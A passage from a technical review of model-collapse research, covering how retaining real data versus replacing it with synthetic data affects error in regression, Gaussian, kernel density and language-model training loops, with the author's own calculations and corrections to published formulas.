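| 2 | 0.200 | 0.150 | 0.200 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.500 | 0.228 | 0.242 | 0.146 |
| 20 | 2.000 | 0.360 | 0.259 | 0.160 |
| 100 | 10.000 | 0.519 | 0.263 | 0.163 |
| Limit | infinite | infinite | 0.264 | 0.164 |

Over 20 rounds, most of the improvement over replacing the data each round comes from the larger sample, which cuts the error from 2.0 to 0.36. Over unlimited rounds, the error stays bounded only if past data are kept, though they need not be real. Keeping the real data lowers the limit by 0.1, the amount of error one full round adds.

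### How fast synthetic samples must grow without retained data

For the Gaussian mean, replacement keeps the error bounded if the synthetic sample grows like t^(1 + a) with a > 0. Xu and colleagues proved that the same growth prevents collapse for unbiased estimators whose typical error shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n and whose large errors are sufficiently rare.

They also worked out how fast the sample must grow to prevent collapse when the estimator is biased. Suppose that one fit to n points has a bias of order n^(−ρ) in a constant direction. If ρ is at least 1, growth slightly faster than t is still enough. If ρ lies between 1/2 and 1, the sample must grow faster than t^(1/ρ), and slower polynomial growth leads to collapse. If the bias stays the same at every sample size, no growth schedule can compensate for it. For maximum likelihood, ρ is usually at least 1. For an exponential distribution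 with rate θ, for example, it overestimates the rate by θ/(n − 1) on average.

A bounded error can still be large. In simulations with n = 100 and 2,000 rounds, Xu and colleagues let the synthetic sample grow like t^1.1 and reported that the mean squared errors of three maximum likelihood estimators stabilised. By their formula, the error for the Gaussian mean reaches 6.9 times its first-round value by round 2,000 and is still rising slowly towards a limit of 11.6 times (own calculation). Round 2,000 alone uses about 430,000 points. Accumulation with 100 new points per round needs a pool of 200,000 by then, and its error stays below 1.645 times the first-round value. To match that error, replacement would need t²n points in round t, or 400 million in round 2,000.

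*From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) compares the two approaches in simulations of multinomial models, which assign a probability to each of finitely many outcomes. Accumulation improved the estimates when each round added a fixed number of points, but not consistently when that number grew. This is plausible because rapidly growing samples already remove most of the noise that accumulation would reduce.

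These results all concern the average error, but a single run can end closer to the truth than it began. Xu and colleagues calculated that, for a Gaussian mean under replacement, the probability of this is always below one half and does not depend on n. For one parameter, it is 14% after 20 rounds of replacement with samples of equal size. The same argument gives 38% after many rounds of accumulation (own calculation).

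### The same ratio in exponential families

The bound might have been a peculiarity of linear regression. Dey and Donoho (2024), in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, showed that it holds for a wide class of models when samples are large. An exponential family is a set of distributions whose density can be written as

exp(η·T(y) − A(η)) × h(y)

where η is the parameter, T(y) summarises the observation, A(η) makes the total probability equal to one, and h(y) does not involve the parameter. The normal, binomial, Poisson and gamma distributions have this form. In Dey and Donoho's models, η is a linear function of the inputs, as in linear, logistic and Poisson regression.

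They make three assumptions:

- Every round draws n new inputs from the same known distribution, so only the responses are synthetic.
- The true responses follow the assumed model exactly, and the third derivatives of A are under control near the true parameter.
- For large n, the estimator's error is approximately an average of separate contributions from the data points. This holds for maximum likelihood under standard conditions, and also for less efficient estimators such as the sample median.

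For a fixed round t, as n goes to infinity, the variance of the estimator approaches t times its round 1 value under replacement and 1 + 1/4 + … + 1/t² times that value under accumulation. The same ratios apply to the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the fitted distribution is from the true one. These ratios are universal, but the variance in round 1 depends on the model and the estimator. In this limit, an estimator fitted to the accumulated pool is always at least as accurate as one fitted to a real sample whose size is 6/π², or about 61%, of the original.

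The proof calculates the estimator's limiting distribution as if all the data were real, then corrects it for the shift in the synthetic batches. This avoids tracking the dependence between rounds directly. A classical result by Lucien Le Cam allows the correction because, even as n grows, no statistical test can reliably tell a synthetic batch from a real one, a relation statisticians call contiguity. It holds here because a fitted parameter typically misses the truth by an amount of order 1/√n, which is hard to detect in n observations. After the correction, the errors follow the same recursion as in linear regression, with the new noise divided by t.

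This limiting process can also be simulated for other ways of weighting the data. Dey and Donoho ran a million simulations of a loop that adds every batch to the pool but trains each model on only n randomly chosen points. The variance ratio appeared to level off above π²/6, but they could not tell whether it converged. For a Gaussian mean with known variance, it converges to about 2.93 (own calculation). Retaining old data can therefore bound the error even when the training set does not grow.

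They also tested logistic regression on four small tabular datasets, including medical records and the Titanic passenger list. Over 50 rounds, the test loss barely rose under accumulation and was much higher under replacement. In a larger test on image features from pretrained networks, accumulation again slowed the rise in loss. Fitting stopped early in this larger test, so the models were not the exact estimates the theory describes.

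### Many rounds at a fixed sample size

Dey and Donoho's theorem fixes the number of rounds t before letting the sample size n grow, so it gives no guarantee for infinitely many rounds at a fixed n. In an example with unknown noise variance, they nevertheless let t go to infinity in the large-sample formula and conclude that the fitted variance vanishes under replacement. The conclusion is correct, but when t is much larger than n, the formula gives a negative variance in almost half of all runs.

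Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, proved a bound for finite samples. They consider models that generate whole data points and are fitted by maximum likelihood to an accumulating pool. Their main assumptions are that the log-likelihood is smooth near the true parameters and that the data carry information about every parameter. With probability at least 1 − δ, the distance of the round-t parameters from the truth is at most

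C × √(log(4d/δ)/n), provided that n ≥ c × (log t + 1)² × (log(7dt/δ))²

where d is the number of parameters and C and c depend on the model family. The required sample size grows only with a power of log t, so even a moderate increase in n covers many more rounds.

Barzilai and Shamir showed that smoothness matters by constructing a family of distributions for which maximum likelihood learns well from real data but can collapse in round 2, even with all the real data still in the pool. The first model is nearly perfect, but it assigns a probability of order 1/n to a region where no real data occur. The probability that at least one of its n synthetic points lands there does not shrink as n grows. The family also contains distributions with an extremely narrow spike, and placing the spike on that point raises the likelihood so much that maximum likelihood selects such a distribution even though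 it fits poorly everywhere else. The construction is artificial, but it shows that keeping the real data is not enough to prevent collapse in every model that learns well from them.

### Bias under accumulation

The π²/6 bound applies to random errors, not to systematic ones. If every synthetic batch is shifted by the same amount b relative to the model that generated it, the shift enters round t with weight 1/t. The total shift is then

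b × (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/t)

which grows like b log t (own calculation). Accumulation slows the drift, which would be (t − 1)b under replacement, but does not stop it. For maximum likelihood, b is usually of order 1/n, so the total is of order (log t)/n. This is consistent with Barzilai and Shamir's requirement that n grow with log t.

The same problem affects penalised regression. Gerstgrasser and colleagues write that their analysis extends readily to ridge and kernel regression. Their claim holds for the noise, but a penalty applied in every round also keeps shrinking the coefficients. If the penalty grows in proportion to the dataset and a single fit keeps 90% of a coefficient, 12% of the coefficient remains after 20 rounds under replacement and 69% under accumulation. After 1,000 rounds of accumulation, 47% remains, and in the limit the model predicts zero (own calculation). If the total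 penalty stays fixed while the dataset grows, its relative effect fades and the coefficients level off before reaching zero. Each component of the function in kernel ridge regression behaves the same way.

### Experiments with neural networks

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also compared replacement and accumulation in three kinds of neural network. The language models were a GPT-2 model with 9 million parameters and Llama-2 models with 12, 42 and about 125 million. These models were trained on TinyStories, 470 million tokens of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the "real" data in this experiment are themselves synthetic. In every round, the researchers generated a dataset of the original size and trained a new model from scratch, usually for one pass over the data. The table gives the cross-entropy on held-out stories, a measure of prediction error (lower is better).

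| Model | Round 1 | Accumulation, round 4 | Replacement, round 4 | Replacement with growing dataset, round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.18 |
| Same, sampling temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | not run |
| Same, one-fifth of the data | 2.56 | 2.28 | 3.21 | 2.91 |
| Same, one-fifth of the data, three passes | 1.99 | 1.87 | 2.62 | not run |
| Llama-2, 12 million | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 | not run |
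| Llama-2, 42 million | 1.90 | 1.76 | 2.52 | not run |
| Llama-2, about 125 million | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | not run |

A sampling temperature below 1 makes a model produce its most likely words more often. At a temperature of 0.3, this bias made replacement far more damaging, but accumulation still kept the loss below its starting value.

The growing-dataset control matches accumulation in dataset size and number of training steps, but its loss in round 4 was 2.18, compared with 1.74 for accumulation. As in the linear theory, this difference comes from retaining old data.

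The loss under accumulation fell in every row, whereas the linear theory predicts a rise. More training is a likely reason, since one pass over the pool in round 4 takes four times as many steps as in round 1. With one-fifth of the data, two extra passes over the original stories lowered the loss from 2.56 to 1.99, more than three added batches of synthetic stories did. No run gave the original stories the same number of steps, so these results are better evidence that accumulation prevents damage than that synthetic stories improve the model.

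The second experiment used GeoDiff, a diffusion model that generates the three-dimensional shapes of molecules, with 40,000 examples from a collection of drug-like molecules. Over eight rounds, the test loss stayed roughly constant under accumulation. Under replacement, it jumped in the first synthetic round and then changed little, unlike the steady growth in linear regression.

The third experiment trained variational autoencoders on CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 photographs of faces, reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. In each round, a model trained for 100 passes over the data and then generated 163,000 new images. Under replacement, the models ended up producing essentially one face. Accumulation preserved major differences such as gender, but the test error still rose slowly and details such as glasses disappeared from the generated faces. The same models could still reconstruct glasses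 and hats in photographs they were given, so they could still represent these features.

Random sampling error alone would level off quickly under accumulation, so a persistent bias may explain the slow rise. Gerstgrasser and colleagues did not test this and did not explain why the result differed from that for language models. They also mention an earlier image experiment by Martínez and colleagues in which quality deteriorated quickly despite accumulation, apparently when each round added twice as much synthetic data as the pool already contained. At that rate, the random errors would add up to only 1.33 times the first round's error, but a constant bias would grow linearly because the newest batch always makes up two-thirds of the pool (own calculation).

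## Accumulating data with Gaussian and kernel density models (2024 to 2025)

In the regression loops, only the labels are synthetic, but *Collapse or Thrive?* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024; presented at ICML 2025) studied models that generate whole data points: Gaussians, kernel density estimates and fine-tuned language models. Replacement damaged all three, and accumulation contained the damage over the rounds tested. An accumulating Gaussian ends up slightly too narrow, while a kernel density estimate becomes too wide and, with a fixed bandwidth, never stops widening.

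### A Gaussian with estimated mean and variance

The theorem of Kazdan and colleagues concerns a one-dimensional Gaussian. Every round adds n points to the pool, and the next model takes its mean and variance from the whole pool. After t rounds, the expected fitted variance is

V × (1 − 1/n) × (1 − 1/(4n)) × (1 − 1/(9n)) × … × (1 − 1/(t²n))

and the expected squared error of the mean is V minus this amount. By a formula of Euler's, the product tends to

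sin(π/√n)/(π/√n)

For n = 100, the limit is 0.9836, so the model loses 1.64% of the variance on average, and the squared error of the mean levels off at 0.0164V. The variance loss is 15.7% for n = 10 and 0.16% for n = 1,000. For large n, the loss is close to π²/(6n), which matches the π²/6 bound from linear regression. Under replacement with n = 100, the same variance estimate would lose 63% of the variance in 100 rounds.

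The proof is algebraic, but the result also follows from a conservation law (own derivation). A Gaussian with the pool's mean and variance generates points whose expected squared distance from the true mean equals the pool's average, so adding them leaves the expected average at V. This average is the sum of the fitted variance and the squared error of the fitted mean, so the expected fitted variance falls short of V by the expected squared error of the mean. As in linear regression, round t adds 1/t of a full sampling error to the mean. That sampling error has variance 1/n times the fitted variance, so the expected variance falls by a fraction 1/(t²n). Turgeman and Tirer prove the same relation in several dimensions and for batches of any size, with the expected covariance falling short by exactly the covariance of the fitted mean.

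*Collapse or Thrive?* defines the variance estimate with the unbiased divisor in its main text but divides by the number of points in its proof. With the unbiased divisor, no variance is lost on average in the first round, and the limiting loss for n = 100 is 0.65% (own calculation). The loss with either divisor is small compared with the variation between runs. The standard deviation of the final fitted variance is about 18% of V, compared with 14% for a single fit to 100 real points (own calculation).

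Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, extend the limit to several dimensions. They give the expected squared Wasserstein-2 distance between the fitted and true distributions as 2(1 − √a) times the total variance, where a is the limiting ratio above. For n = 100 in one dimension, that is 0.016V. The formula leaves out the variation in the fitted standard deviation between runs. Including it gives about 0.025V (own calculation), which is still only 1.6 times the distance after round 1.

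Qiao and colleagues also show that selection can undo this stability. Their motivating example is hospitals or banks that screen synthetic data against a small local dataset. In their model, each round adds only the synthetic points closest to a target to the pool. If the fitted model stays close enough to the target for their local analysis to apply, its mean converges to the target and its variance falls to zero like a power of t, even though the pool still contains all the real data. If the target is the true mean, samples are large and each round keeps the nearest half of the points, the kept points have 14% of the fitted variance, and after 100 rounds the pool's variance is about 2% of V (own calculation).

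### Why kernel density estimates widen

A kernel density estimate assumes no particular shape for the distribution. In the notation of Sheather (2004), the estimated density at x is

(1/(nh)) × the sum over i of K((x − Xᵢ)/h)

where the Xᵢ are the n data points, K is a bump with total area one, and h is the bandwidth. To sample from an estimate with a Gaussian kernel, one picks a data point at random and adds Gaussian noise with variance h². A generated point is thus a blurred copy of a training point, and its distribution is wider than the data by h². Statisticians call this variance inflation, a term that Jones (1991) used in *On correcting for variance inflation in kernel density estimation*.

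In a training loop, the blur compounds. Under replacement, every point is a copy of a copy, and each round adds another h² to its expected squared distance from the true mean. For a point drawn from the density of round t, this distance is

V + th²

Under accumulation, a generated point may descend from any earlier batch, including the real one. If M is the pool's expected squared distance from the true mean after t rounds, the next batch has M + h². This batch makes up 1/(t + 1) of the new pool, so it raises the pool's average by h²/(t + 1). Adding up these increases, plus the blur of the current fit, gives

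V + h² × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/t)

which grows like h² log t. Accumulation slows the widening but does not stop it. Unlike the sampling errors of a Gaussian mean, which have random signs and contribute 1/t² each, the blur always increases the spread and contributes 1/t.

A bandwidth that shrinks as the pool grows solves the problem. With bandwidth h(s) in round s, the added variance is

h(t)² + h(1)²/2 + h(2)²/3 + … + h(t − 1)²/t

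and this stays bounded if h² falls like any power of 1/s. Standard theory recommends a bandwidth proportional to the number of data points to the power −1/5, which gives h² a decay of s^(−2/5) under accumulation. The table shows a bandwidth of 0.4 standard deviations in round 1 and n = 100 (own calculation, as are all the formulas for the spread above).

| Expected squared distance from the true mean, relative to V | Round 1 | Round 10 | Round 100 | Round 1,000 | Limit |
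|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement, fixed bandwidth | 1.16 | 2.60 | 17.0 | 161 | infinite |
| Accumulation, fixed bandwidth | 1.16 | 1.47 | 1.83 | 2.20 | infinite |
| Accumulation, shrinking bandwidth | 1.16 | 1.28 | 1.33 | 1.36 | 1.37 |

Under replacement, much of this spread eventually comes from the fitted density drifting rather than widening. In each round, drawing only n points removes a fraction 1/n of the variance, as it does for a Gaussian, while the kernel adds h². The expected variance of a single fitted density therefore settles where these balance, at nh², or 16V in this example. After that, the density drifts away from the true mean at a constant width. If h² is smaller than V/n, the kernel adds too little to offset the loss, and the estimate narrows like a Gaussian.

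Replacement could also avoid the divergence if each round used a larger sample and therefore a smaller bandwidth. With the standard bandwidth, the sample size would have to grow faster than t^(5/2), compared with slightly faster than t for the mean of a Gaussian. Recalculating the bandwidth from the data each round does not help when n is constant. A common rule of thumb sets h to 1.06 times the sample standard deviation times n^(−1/5). For n = 100, this multiplies the variance by about 1.17 each round, so the distribution's width grows exponentially (own calculations).

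### The theorems and tests on toy data

Kazdan and colleagues prove three results about these loops, all for the average density, which amounts to assuming unlimited samples. When the bandwidth h is fixed and each round's data replace the previous round's, the model after t rounds equals the true density smoothed with bandwidth h√t, in agreement with V + th². Its negative log-likelihood on real test data, a measure of how poorly the model predicts them, grows without limit.

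The second result is that this loss also diverges under accumulation. The proof splits the density into waves of different frequencies. Smoothing multiplies each wave by a factor κ, which is close to 1 for broad features and close to 0 for fine ones. Each round of replacement multiplies the wave by κ again. Under accumulation, round t multiplies the wave in the pool by 1 − (1 − κ)/t, which approaches 1 as t grows. After 100 rounds, a feature with κ = 0.9 keeps 59% of its strength in the fitted density under accumulation and 0.003% under replacement (own calculation). Every feature eventually fades in both regimes.

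The paper's abstract nevertheless reports that test losses do not diverge under accumulation. With a fixed bandwidth, the loss does diverge in the limit, but too slowly to notice in the experiments. If the data are Gaussian, the sample is large and the bandwidth is the one in the table, the loss exceeds its minimum by only about 0.08 after 100 rounds of accumulation and by about 0.25 after a million. Under replacement, the excess is already 0.95 after 100 rounds. These figures assume that the fitted density is Gaussian (own calculation).

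The third result covers accumulation with a bandwidth proportional to (tn)^(−1/5) and proves that the variance stays finite. In the proof, the added variance tends to 3.1 times its first-round value, because each batch keeps the bandwidth of its own round. Applying the current bandwidth to the whole pool, as in the table, gives 2.3 times (own calculation). (The last line of the printed proof has an exponent of 4 where 7/5 is correct.)

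Kazdan and colleagues tested the loops on four toy datasets from the software library scikit-learn: separate clusters, concentric circles, interlocking crescents and a rolled-up sheet. They ran 100 rounds with between 10 and 1,000 points per round and fixed bandwidths of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0. On all four datasets, the loss on real test data rose steadily under replacement but not under accumulation.

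In some settings, training on accumulated data gave a lower loss than training on the real data alone. Kazdan and colleagues explain that when the initial bandwidth is too small, repeated fitting widens the estimate and brings the effective bandwidth closer to its best value. With a bandwidth of h = 0.1, 100 rounds of accumulation add as much variance as a single fit with a bandwidth of about 0.23, and 100 rounds of replacement add as much as a single fit with a bandwidth of 1.0 (own calculation). The improvement is therefore weak evidence for the value of synthetic data, since a better bandwidth could achieve the same effect without them.

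### Training on a fixed-size sample of the pool

Full accumulation requires ever larger training runs, so Kazdan and colleagues also tested the loop that Dey and Donoho had simulated, in which each model trains on only n random points from the pool. The real share of this sample falls towards zero, as it does under full accumulation, but the sample does not grow to compensate. They ran this loop with Gaussians, kernel density estimates, linear regression, language models trained on TinyStories and fine-tuned language models. In all five settings, the test loss rose faster than under full accumulation and more slowly than under replacement, and it tended to level off.

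For the Gaussian, the conservation law explains the plateau. A random sample of the pool has the same expected squared distance from the true mean as the whole pool, so the expected variance is again below the true variance by the expected squared error of the estimated mean. In large samples, that error tends to 2.93V/n, the same limit as for a Gaussian with known variance. With n = 100, the variance falls by about 2.9% when the loop trains on a random sample, compared with 1.6% when it trains on the whole pool (own calculation).

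Kernel density estimates have no such plateau. The expected spread follows the same formula as under full accumulation, but the training set stays the same size, so a bandwidth chosen for that size no longer shrinks. The added variance therefore keeps growing like log t, even with the standard choice of bandwidth (own calculation). Over 100 rounds, this growth is easy to mistake for levelling off.

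### Gemma 2 and the number of real examples

The language-model tests used Gemma 2, a family of open-weight models from Google, and HelpSteer2, a dataset of prompts and responses from Nvidia. Each round fine-tuned a pretrained model, meaning that it trained the model further, and then generated new responses. The loss on real test data rose over the rounds under replacement but stayed close to its starting level under accumulation.

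In a separate experiment, Kazdan and colleagues tested whether the number of real examples or their share of the training set matters more, a question Gerstgrasser and colleagues had raised. They fine-tuned the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 and used it to generate 100,000 responses, of which 55,000 remained after they removed those longer than 512 tokens. They then fine-tuned new models on mixtures of 128 to 12,000 real examples and up to 40,000 synthetic ones.

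The number of real examples, transformed to 1/√n, explained 59% of the variation in test loss on its own, and the logarithm of the share of real data explained 34% on its own. Adding either to a model that already contained the other significantly improved the fit. The two percentages overlap because a mixture with more real examples usually also has a higher share of real data.

With 1,024 or fewer real examples, adding a modest number of synthetic examples lowered the loss, and adding about 1,024 worked best. With more real examples, adding synthetic data almost always raised the loss, and purely real datasets gave better results than mixtures with ten times as many real examples.

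The gain at small n is consistent with the Gaussian example with a fixed real sample. In that example, the generator is trained only on the real data that the next model also receives. Here, one generator fine-tuned on HelpSteer2 produced the synthetic responses for every mixture, so they could pass on information from real examples that the smaller mixtures lacked. The experiment covers only one round of synthetic data, so it does not show how the benefit would change over more rounds.

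### When repeated maximum likelihood stays close to the truth

The Gaussian and the kernel density estimate behave differently even though both loops keep all the real data. Barzilai and Shamir looked for general conditions under which accumulation works. Their finite-sample bound, which keeps the error at order 1/√n while n exceeds a power of log t, rests on three groups of assumptions:

- The true parameters lie inside the parameter space, different parameters give different distributions, and every distribution in the family allows the same set of outcomes.
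- Near the true parameters, the gradient of the log-likelihood has tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, and the second and third derivatives are bounded for every possible data point.
- Near the true parameters, the Fisher information is at least some positive constant in every direction. Fisher information measures how sharply the data distinguish between neighbouring parameter values.

The proof tracks how the parameters change from one round to the next. The previous model maximises the likelihood of the older data, so only the newest batch moves the parameters. To a first approximation, round t changes them by 1/t times the average gradient on the new batch, rescaled by the Fisher information. The previous model generated this batch, so the expected gradient is zero at that model's parameters. The changes therefore average zero, and their variances add in proportion to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 +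 …, as in linear regression.

Corrections remain because the actual curvature of the log-likelihood differs slightly from the Fisher information and depends on the same data. These corrections need not cancel, and their sum can grow like (log t)²/n. The condition on n keeps this sum below 1/√n.

For a given n, the guarantee therefore holds for only a finite number of rounds, as Turgeman and Tirer point out. The condition allows on the order of exp((n/c)^(1/4)) rounds, where the constant c depends on the family (own calculation). For the Gaussian, this limit comes from the method of proof, since Turgeman and Tirer bound the errors of its mean and covariance for every t.

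The assumptions are also stricter than necessary. They cover a Gaussian with known variance but not one with unknown variance, because the second derivative with respect to the variance contains the squared distance of a data point from the mean, which is unbounded. Kazdan and colleagues proved that accumulation works even when the variance is unknown. Barzilai and Shamir believe that weaker assumptions would suffice.

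They also write that neural networks mostly satisfy the assumptions, at least approximately. Networks with the usual softmax output do give every outcome a positive probability. The third assumption is harder to defend. In many networks, you can scale up one layer's weights and scale down the next layer's without changing the output, so the Fisher information is zero in that direction (own argument).

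### Collapse although the real data remain

In Barzilai and Shamir's example of collapse in round 2, the true distribution is uniform between 0 and 1. The model family has two parameters, a (between 0 and 1/4) and μ, and mixes four uniform distributions:

- weight 1/2 on the interval from 0 to 1
- weight (1 − a)/2 on the interval from 0 to 1 − 2a
- weight a/4 on the interval from 2 to 3
- weight a/4 on a narrow interval that starts at μ, somewhere between 2 and 3

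The true distribution has a = 0. With real data, maximum likelihood raises a until 1 − 2a equals the largest data point, because this concentrates the density where the data are. The largest of n points is typically about 1/n below 1, so a is about 1/(2n) and the first model is almost exact.

However, this model places a probability of a/2 between 2 and 3. For large n, the chance that at least one of its n synthetic points lands there is 20% (own calculation). If one does, the second fit always has a above 1/10 and places its narrow interval on a stray point. The family makes this interval extremely narrow for such values of a. The second model then misplaces between 10% and 25% of the total probability (own calculation), however large n is. The required narrowness depends on n, so this argument needs a different family for each sample size.

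A more elaborate construction uses a single family for every n. Its distributions cover the intervals from 0 to 1, from 1 to 2, and so on, and each fitted model has a small probability of generating a point in the next interval. The real data all lie in the first interval, but the synthetic points reach later intervals over successive rounds. The family also contains distributions with half their probability in a very narrow spike. Once a synthetic point is far enough out, maximum likelihood selects one of these distributions, and the model misplaces at least three-eighths of the probability.

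The number of rounds until this happens grows with n, but the family can be designed so that this number grows arbitrarily slowly, for instance in proportion to log log n. A larger sample then gives almost no protection. By contrast, under the assumptions of the positive theorem, the number of safe rounds grows faster than any power of n.

Barzilai and Shamir attribute both failures to a lack of smoothness, meaning that a small change in the parameters drastically changes the distribution. They suspect that any counterexample must lack smoothness in this way, and support this with a simulation using densities of the form θx^(θ − 1) between 0 and 1. Over 100 rounds of accumulation, the error grew by a factor of 1.25 for θ = 1 and 3.27 for θ = 0.1, which they describe as the less smooth case.

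This comparison does not test smoothness, because −log x follows an exponential distribution with rate θ, and changing θ only changes its scale. Exact maximum likelihood therefore has the same distribution of relative errors for every θ, and the expected growth factor is √(π²/6) ≈ 1.28 in both cases (own calculation). The larger value must come from the numerical optimisation or from chance, as each figure averages only 50 runs.

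## When synthetic data leave a permanent error in linear and kernel regression (2024 to 2026)

In the loops described so far, the synthetic data come from earlier models in the same loop, so their quality improves when those models are trained on more data. *Strong Model Collapse* instead studies a single round of training on synthetic data whose labels are wrong by a fixed amount. It proves that a constant share of such data leaves an error floor even in ordinary linear regression. This result is compatible with the positive theorems because they make different assumptions about where the synthetic data come from.

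### Two data sources with different labels

The training set contains n real and m synthetic points. Let N = n + m be the total and p = m/N the synthetic share. Both sources draw their inputs from the same Gaussian distribution, but the real labels follow x·β plus noise and the synthetic labels follow x·(β + δ) plus noise. The mismatch δ is random, averages zero and is independent of β. The quality measure c² is the expected squared difference between the two noise-free labels, so a lower value means better synthetic data. (The paper's general definition divides this quantity by d, but its formulas for inputs with equal variance in all directions need the undivided value.)

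With X for the table of all inputs and Z for the synthetic part of it, least squares on the pooled data returns

β + (XᵀX)⁻¹ZᵀZδ + an error from the label noise

The matrix in front of δ measures how much of the information about each direction comes from synthetic points. When N is much larger than d, this matrix is close to p times the identity, so the fit misses β by about pδ. The test error is then approximately

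σ²d/N + p²c²

The first term vanishes as the dataset grows, and the second does not. The paper also gives the exact limit when d and N grow in proportion. With φ = d/N below 1, it is

σ²φ/(1 − φ) + [p² + p(1 − p)φ/(1 − φ)] × c²

The extra part in the square brackets appears because the synthetic share varies by chance from one direction to another.

*Strong Model Collapse* states in its abstract that as little as one synthetic point per thousand can stop larger datasets from improving performance. This is true in the limit, but the floor depends on the square of the synthetic share p, so a small share matters only for very large datasets. The table shows when the floor equals the error from label noise, for σ² = c² = 1 (own calculation).

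| Synthetic share p | Error floor | Points per dimension at which the floor equals the noise term |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.000001 | 1,000,000 |

Synthetic data start to do more harm than good earlier than this. Discarding them gives an error of σ²d/n, which is lower than the pooled error once σ²d/n falls below pc². This happens at 10 real points per dimension for p = 0.1 and at 1,000 for p = 0.001 (own calculation).

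The paper's general theorem covers ridge regression and inputs with unequal variances. The test error is B + V + ζ, where B and V are the bias and variance that ridge regression would have without a mismatch, and ζ is the additional error from δ. For N much larger than d, ζ is p² times a version of c² in which the contribution of each direction with input variance s is multiplied by (s/(s + λ))². The ridge penalty λ therefore lowers the floor, but it adds bias that does not vanish either. If all inputs have variance 1 and the squared length of β is 1, the best penalty lowers a floor of 0.01 only to 0.0099 (own calculation).

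When d exceeds N, an appendix gives the extra error as roughly pc² for very large d, but that formula omits a factor. Under the general theorem, the extra error without a penalty is c² × m(d − m)/(d(d − N)), which tends to zero as d grows with the sample sizes fixed (own calculation). The model learns almost nothing from either source in that limit, so increasing d is not a defence against bad data.

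Wrong inputs do less damage than wrong labels. *High-dimensional Analysis of Synthetic Data Selection* (2025) examines linear models whose synthetic inputs have a different mean and covariance from the real ones. When the training set contains both sources and has more points than parameters, the error depends on the two covariances but not on the means. If the labels follow the true β, least squares is unbiased wherever the inputs lie, so no permanent error remains as long as the inputs cover every direction.

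### Larger models and the mismatch

To study model size, *Strong Model Collapse* replaces the d inputs with q random linear combinations of them and fits a regression on those q features. This is a two-layer linear network of width q whose first layer is random and untrained. The error is again B + V + ζ, and ζ again has a part proportional to p² that more data do not remove. All three terms become infinite at q = N, the interpolation threshold, where the model has just enough features to fit every training label exactly. The error rises towards this point and falls beyond it, a pattern called double descent.

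One simulation used d = 600, N = 500 and values of c² from 0 to 1. With 50 synthetic points among the 500, the largest models did best when c² was at most 0.1, and models of intermediate width did best when c² was 0.5 or 1. Replacing more of the real data raised errors across the range of widths. The smallest models never did best, since they fit poorly even when all the data are real. The paper concludes that a sizeable mismatch usually harms larger models more, but that this can reverse beyond the interpolation threshold.

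Experiments on MNIST tested for the same effects in trained networks. A two-layer network supplied synthetic labels with added noise, and new models learned to predict the labels as numbers under a squared loss. One version had a random first layer with 100,000 units, and another had 2,000 units and was trained throughout. In both, a larger synthetic share made the error fall more slowly as data were added, and the error eventually stopped falling. In a separate test on 10,000 to 50,000 examples with only synthetic labels, performance degraded more in wider networks. The set-up closely matches the theory, including its main assumption that the source of the synthetic labels never improves.

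The evidence for an error floor in language models is weaker. A GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters was trained on BabiStories, a set of 2.2 million simple stories written by a larger language model, and then generated new continuations of the same story openings. New models were then trained on mixtures of the original and generated stories. Even a moderate share of generated stories slowed the improvement from additional tokens. The authors expected a plateau to follow but did not observe one.

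They also trained models with 12, 18 and 24 layers on synthetic stories alone. The deeper models had lower test loss when trained on less than about 10 billion tokens, and the shallower ones did when trained on more than about 30 billion. The paper attributes this to the interpolation threshold. Repetition may also have contributed, since larger models generally overfit repeated data sooner. The synthetic set was ten times the size of the original, or roughly 4 to 11 billion tokens judging by the story lengths in the paper (own estimate), so training on 30 billion meant several passes over the same stories.

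### Giving the two sources different weights

Suppose that, instead of pooling, a modeller gives weight w to the real data as a whole and 1 − w to the synthetic data. When d is small compared with n and m, the weighted fit is approximately w times the fit to the real data plus 1 − w times the fit to the synthetic data. The first has only a noise error, of size σ²d/n. The second has a noise error of σ²d/m and the mismatch c². The errors are uncorrelated, so the test error is

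(1 − w)²c² + w²σ²d/n + (1 − w)²σ²d/m

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best weight,

w = (c² + σ²d/m)/(c² + σ²d/m + σ²d/n)

The table applies these formulas to d = 100, n = 1,000, σ² = 1 and c² = 0.5 (own calculation).

| Training data | Weight w on real data | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 real points alone | 1 | 0.100 |
| Pooled with 111 synthetic points | 0.90 | 0.095 |
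| Pooled with 10,000 synthetic points | 0.09 | 0.422 |
| 10,000 synthetic points, best weight | 0.84 | 0.084 |
| 10,000 synthetic points alone | 0 | 0.510 |

Pooling all 10,000 synthetic points quadruples the error, while the best weight reduces it by a sixth. The second row shows the best result pooling can achieve in this example, which requires throwing away 99% of the synthetic data.

At the best weight, the reciprocals of the two sources' errors add up:

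1/error = n/(σ²d) + 1/(c² + σ²d/m)

The synthetic data therefore lower the error as much as a fixed number of additional real points would. That number is σ²d/(c² + σ²d/m), which is 196 in this example and would rise only to σ²d/c² = 200 with unlimited synthetic data. The benefit shrinks as real data are added. It is useful with 1,000 real points, but with 10,000 it lowers the error by only 2% (own calculation). The error no longer has a floor, because the best weight on synthetic data shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, whereas any constant weight 1 − w leaves a floor of (1 − w)²c².

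*Strong Model Collapse* reaches the same conclusion, but its formulas for weighted mixing are wrong. In its text and plots, the best weight on synthetic data tends to zero as N/d grows, but the printed formula for that weight tends to one. The proof swaps the weights of the two sources. The printed test error also gives a floor of p⁴c² instead of p²c² at the weight that corresponds to pooling. The errors appear in both the 2024 preprint and the version published at ICLR 2025. The formula derived above agrees with the pooled result when w = n/N.

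### When data from another source help

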